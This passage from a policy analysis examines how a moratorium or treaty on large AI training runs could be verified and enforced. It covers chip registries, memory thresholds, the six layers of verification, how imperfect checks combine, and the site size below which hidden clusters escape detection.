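These ratings are one researcher's judgements, not measurements. No measure rates "high" against a state. But a domestic moratorium mostly has to restrain companies, and against them a registry and informants both rate well without live readings of what the chips are computing.

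Bandwidth caps would make evasion very expensive, since distributed training to 10^25 FLOP costs billions of dollars at 10 megabits per second. But a government would have to slow everyone's internet far below today's speeds, because a secret site could be in an ordinary street. Monitoring traffic fails because most of it is encrypted and each site in a 10^25 FLOP run needs less than 40 megabits per second, below the average American home's upload speed of 57. A developer with a slightly faster connection could also vary the timing and volume of its messages to make them look like almost any other traffic.

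A registry is especially useful against distributed training because it needs more chips. If many registered chips suddenly stopped responding to location checks, that would be a warning. An evader could avoid triggering it by adding old, unregistered chips to the run.

### The memory threshold

The treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is based only on processing speed. Fifty A100s fall just below it but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory between them, more than three times as much as 16 H100s, so they can train a much larger model. Rahman would therefore also require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Ordinary research workstations and standard eight-GPU servers would remain exempt.

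Rahman estimates that this would reduce the largest model an unregistered site could hold from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. The evader would need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run would rise by about 50%, from roughly $31 million to $46 million. MIRI's earlier summary had said that the rule "nearly doubles" the cost. More sites would also need more deliveries and staff, so someone would be more likely to notice.

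Rahman's other results make the rule look weaker. The cheapest arrangements for 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP already use sixteen H100s at each site, which have exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so the rule would not affect them. It also would not affect the cheapest way to reach 10^25 FLOP over 300-megabit connections, which needs 23 such sites and costs $18.6 million. The resulting model would be worse than the one from the 34 sites, but the run would still break a limit of 10^25. Rahman notes that a fast connection costs very little compared with the hardware at each site. The threshold is easy to adopt, but it mainly hinders a developer who has slow connections and cares about model quality.

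### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six "largely independent" layers of verification. Each should in principle be able to confirm that work is declared accurately, that known datacentres do no undeclared work, and that nobody has a large hidden collection of chips.

| Layer | How it reveals a violation | How it can fail | Works on chips already sold? |
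|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip signs a record of its work | The owner exploits a flaw in the chip | Often not; some may need replacing |
| Network taps | The traffic does not match the declared work | Taps miss some links between chips | Yes, though the strongest taps need redesigned equipment |
| Sensors outside the chip | Power use or a rerun of the work contradicts the declaration | Measurements are imprecise | Yes |
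| Whistleblower programmes | An insider reports it | Few people know, or all are loyal | Yes |
| Interviews with staff | Answers contradict each other | Staff lie convincingly | Yes |
| National intelligence | Spies or intercepted messages expose it | The evader has good security | Yes |

Finding hidden clusters requires measures outside the datacentre as well as the technical layers. Inspectors could follow random samples of chips from the factory to the scrapyard, or manufacturers could build chips and servers that don't run without permission. Replacing insecure chips would be expensive. Four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and the world now has many times that number of chips.

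The three layers that rely on people could start soon, while the other three need more research before they could withstand a determined state. The paper also covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. A site with sixteen chips is far below that scale, and so is a whole distributed run with 544.

It counts workload classification, the main purpose of live chip readings in most proposals, as a supplementary method alongside satellite images and financial audits. Classification can show that a chip is being used for training, but not whether the training breaks a detailed rule about models, data or code. It is more useful for enforcing a simple cap on training, which requires less detail.

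Unlike the paper, Harack and colleagues consider informants and interviews too unreliable for an agreement to depend on, and would use them alongside hardware. Their caution seems right for a secretive government, but excessive for a company with hundreds of employees who can freely talk to the police.

### Combining imperfect checks

Checks that often fail can still be effective together. Suppose that inspections, informants and purchase records each miss 40% of violations. If their failures are unrelated, the share that escapes all three is:

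0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064

Together they miss only 6.4% of violations and detect nearly 94%.

Real checks are not fully independent, because the same advantages often defeat several of them. A developer that bought its chips years ago leaves no recent trail for banks, customs officials or a new registry. A government that runs a secret project may control the banks, the police and the employees' passports. Suppose that one violator in five is so well protected that each check misses it 90% of the time, while each check misses the others only 27.5% of the time. Each check still misses 40% overall, but the combined miss rate is now:

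0.2 × 0.9³ + 0.8 × 0.275³ ≈ 0.16

So 16% of violations escape, two and a half times as many as before, and nine-tenths of those belong to the best-protected violators.

Checks can also reinforce one another. A developer who hides a cluster from satellites by building it underwater has to hire specialist contractors, any of whom might talk. Longer runs are also more likely to be discovered. A regulator with a 10% chance each month of discovering a given run will discover 47% of six-month runs and 92% of two-year runs. An evader can finish sooner, but only by using more chips and probably more sites.

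Adding checks increases false alarms too. If each of three independent checks wrongly flags 1% of honest owners, about 3% will be flagged at least once, or nearly 300 out of 10,000. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* stresses that such checks only detect violations, so officials have to investigate suspicions and act on those they confirm. Without investigators, a regulator would gain little from either these checks or real-time monitoring.

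### What governments could verify

Harack and colleagues ask which international agreements would be verifiable under four deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that distributed training loses little efficiency, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that treaties have to cover that work too.

On these assumptions, they conclude that governments could not yet verify rules about what datacentres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Rules on AI weapons would still be hard to verify then. Pooling chips or money in a joint international project is verifiable today, because members can normally see how the project uses their contributions.

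Harack and colleagues' plan for datacentres relies on checks after the fact rather than a central live feed. Chips or network equipment would produce hashed records of the work. The owner would later reveal the originals inside a neutral datacentre, where software would check them against the rules and report only the result. They think engineers might be able to design, build and install equipment outside the chips in as little as several months. The delay could let a company finish a prohibited run before anyone noticed, but they accept it as a possible starting point, partly because some governments would insist on it to protect their secrets.

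To find undeclared hardware, governments would rely on satellites and intelligence, and if distributed training is efficient, even small datacentres would matter.

### The size below which enforcement fails

*How to Catch a GPU* examines the size at which each part of an enforcement system stops working. Supervising known chips costs more as the limit falls, because more people own enough chips to break it, but it never becomes impossible. The same is true of tracking new chips while so few factories can make them. Finding hidden chips does stop working below some size, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. The last column of the table assumes ninety days of training at half speed.

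| H100-equivalents at one site | What an outsider might notice | Largest run |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very large cooling plant and power supply | 4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 10,000 | A cooling plant too large for the building | 4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 × 10^23 FLOP |

If the owner doesn't try to hide the site, detection is mostly reliable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents and gets much worse below that. If the owner does try to hide it, nobody can rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000. Detection from outside could therefore support a limit of about 4 × 10^25 FLOP against violators who don't hide their sites, but the limit would have to be about ten times higher for those who do. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is well below both.

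The figure of 10,000 is uncertain because it rests on one analysis, in which software identified every datacentre above 10 megawatts in satellite images but missed the few smaller ones in the sample. Intelligence agencies may do better. The figure also applies only to single sites. A distributed run may have no site large enough to find, so a limit on such runs depends on how many chips are missing from the register.

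Better algorithms make this worse. If they keep improving at their present rate, then in a little over two years a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could train a model equivalent to Grok 4 in ninety days.

Tracking every new chip from the factory would do more to enforce a moratorium than real-time monitoring would. Inspectors would then only have to search for chips that owners hid before the moratorium began.
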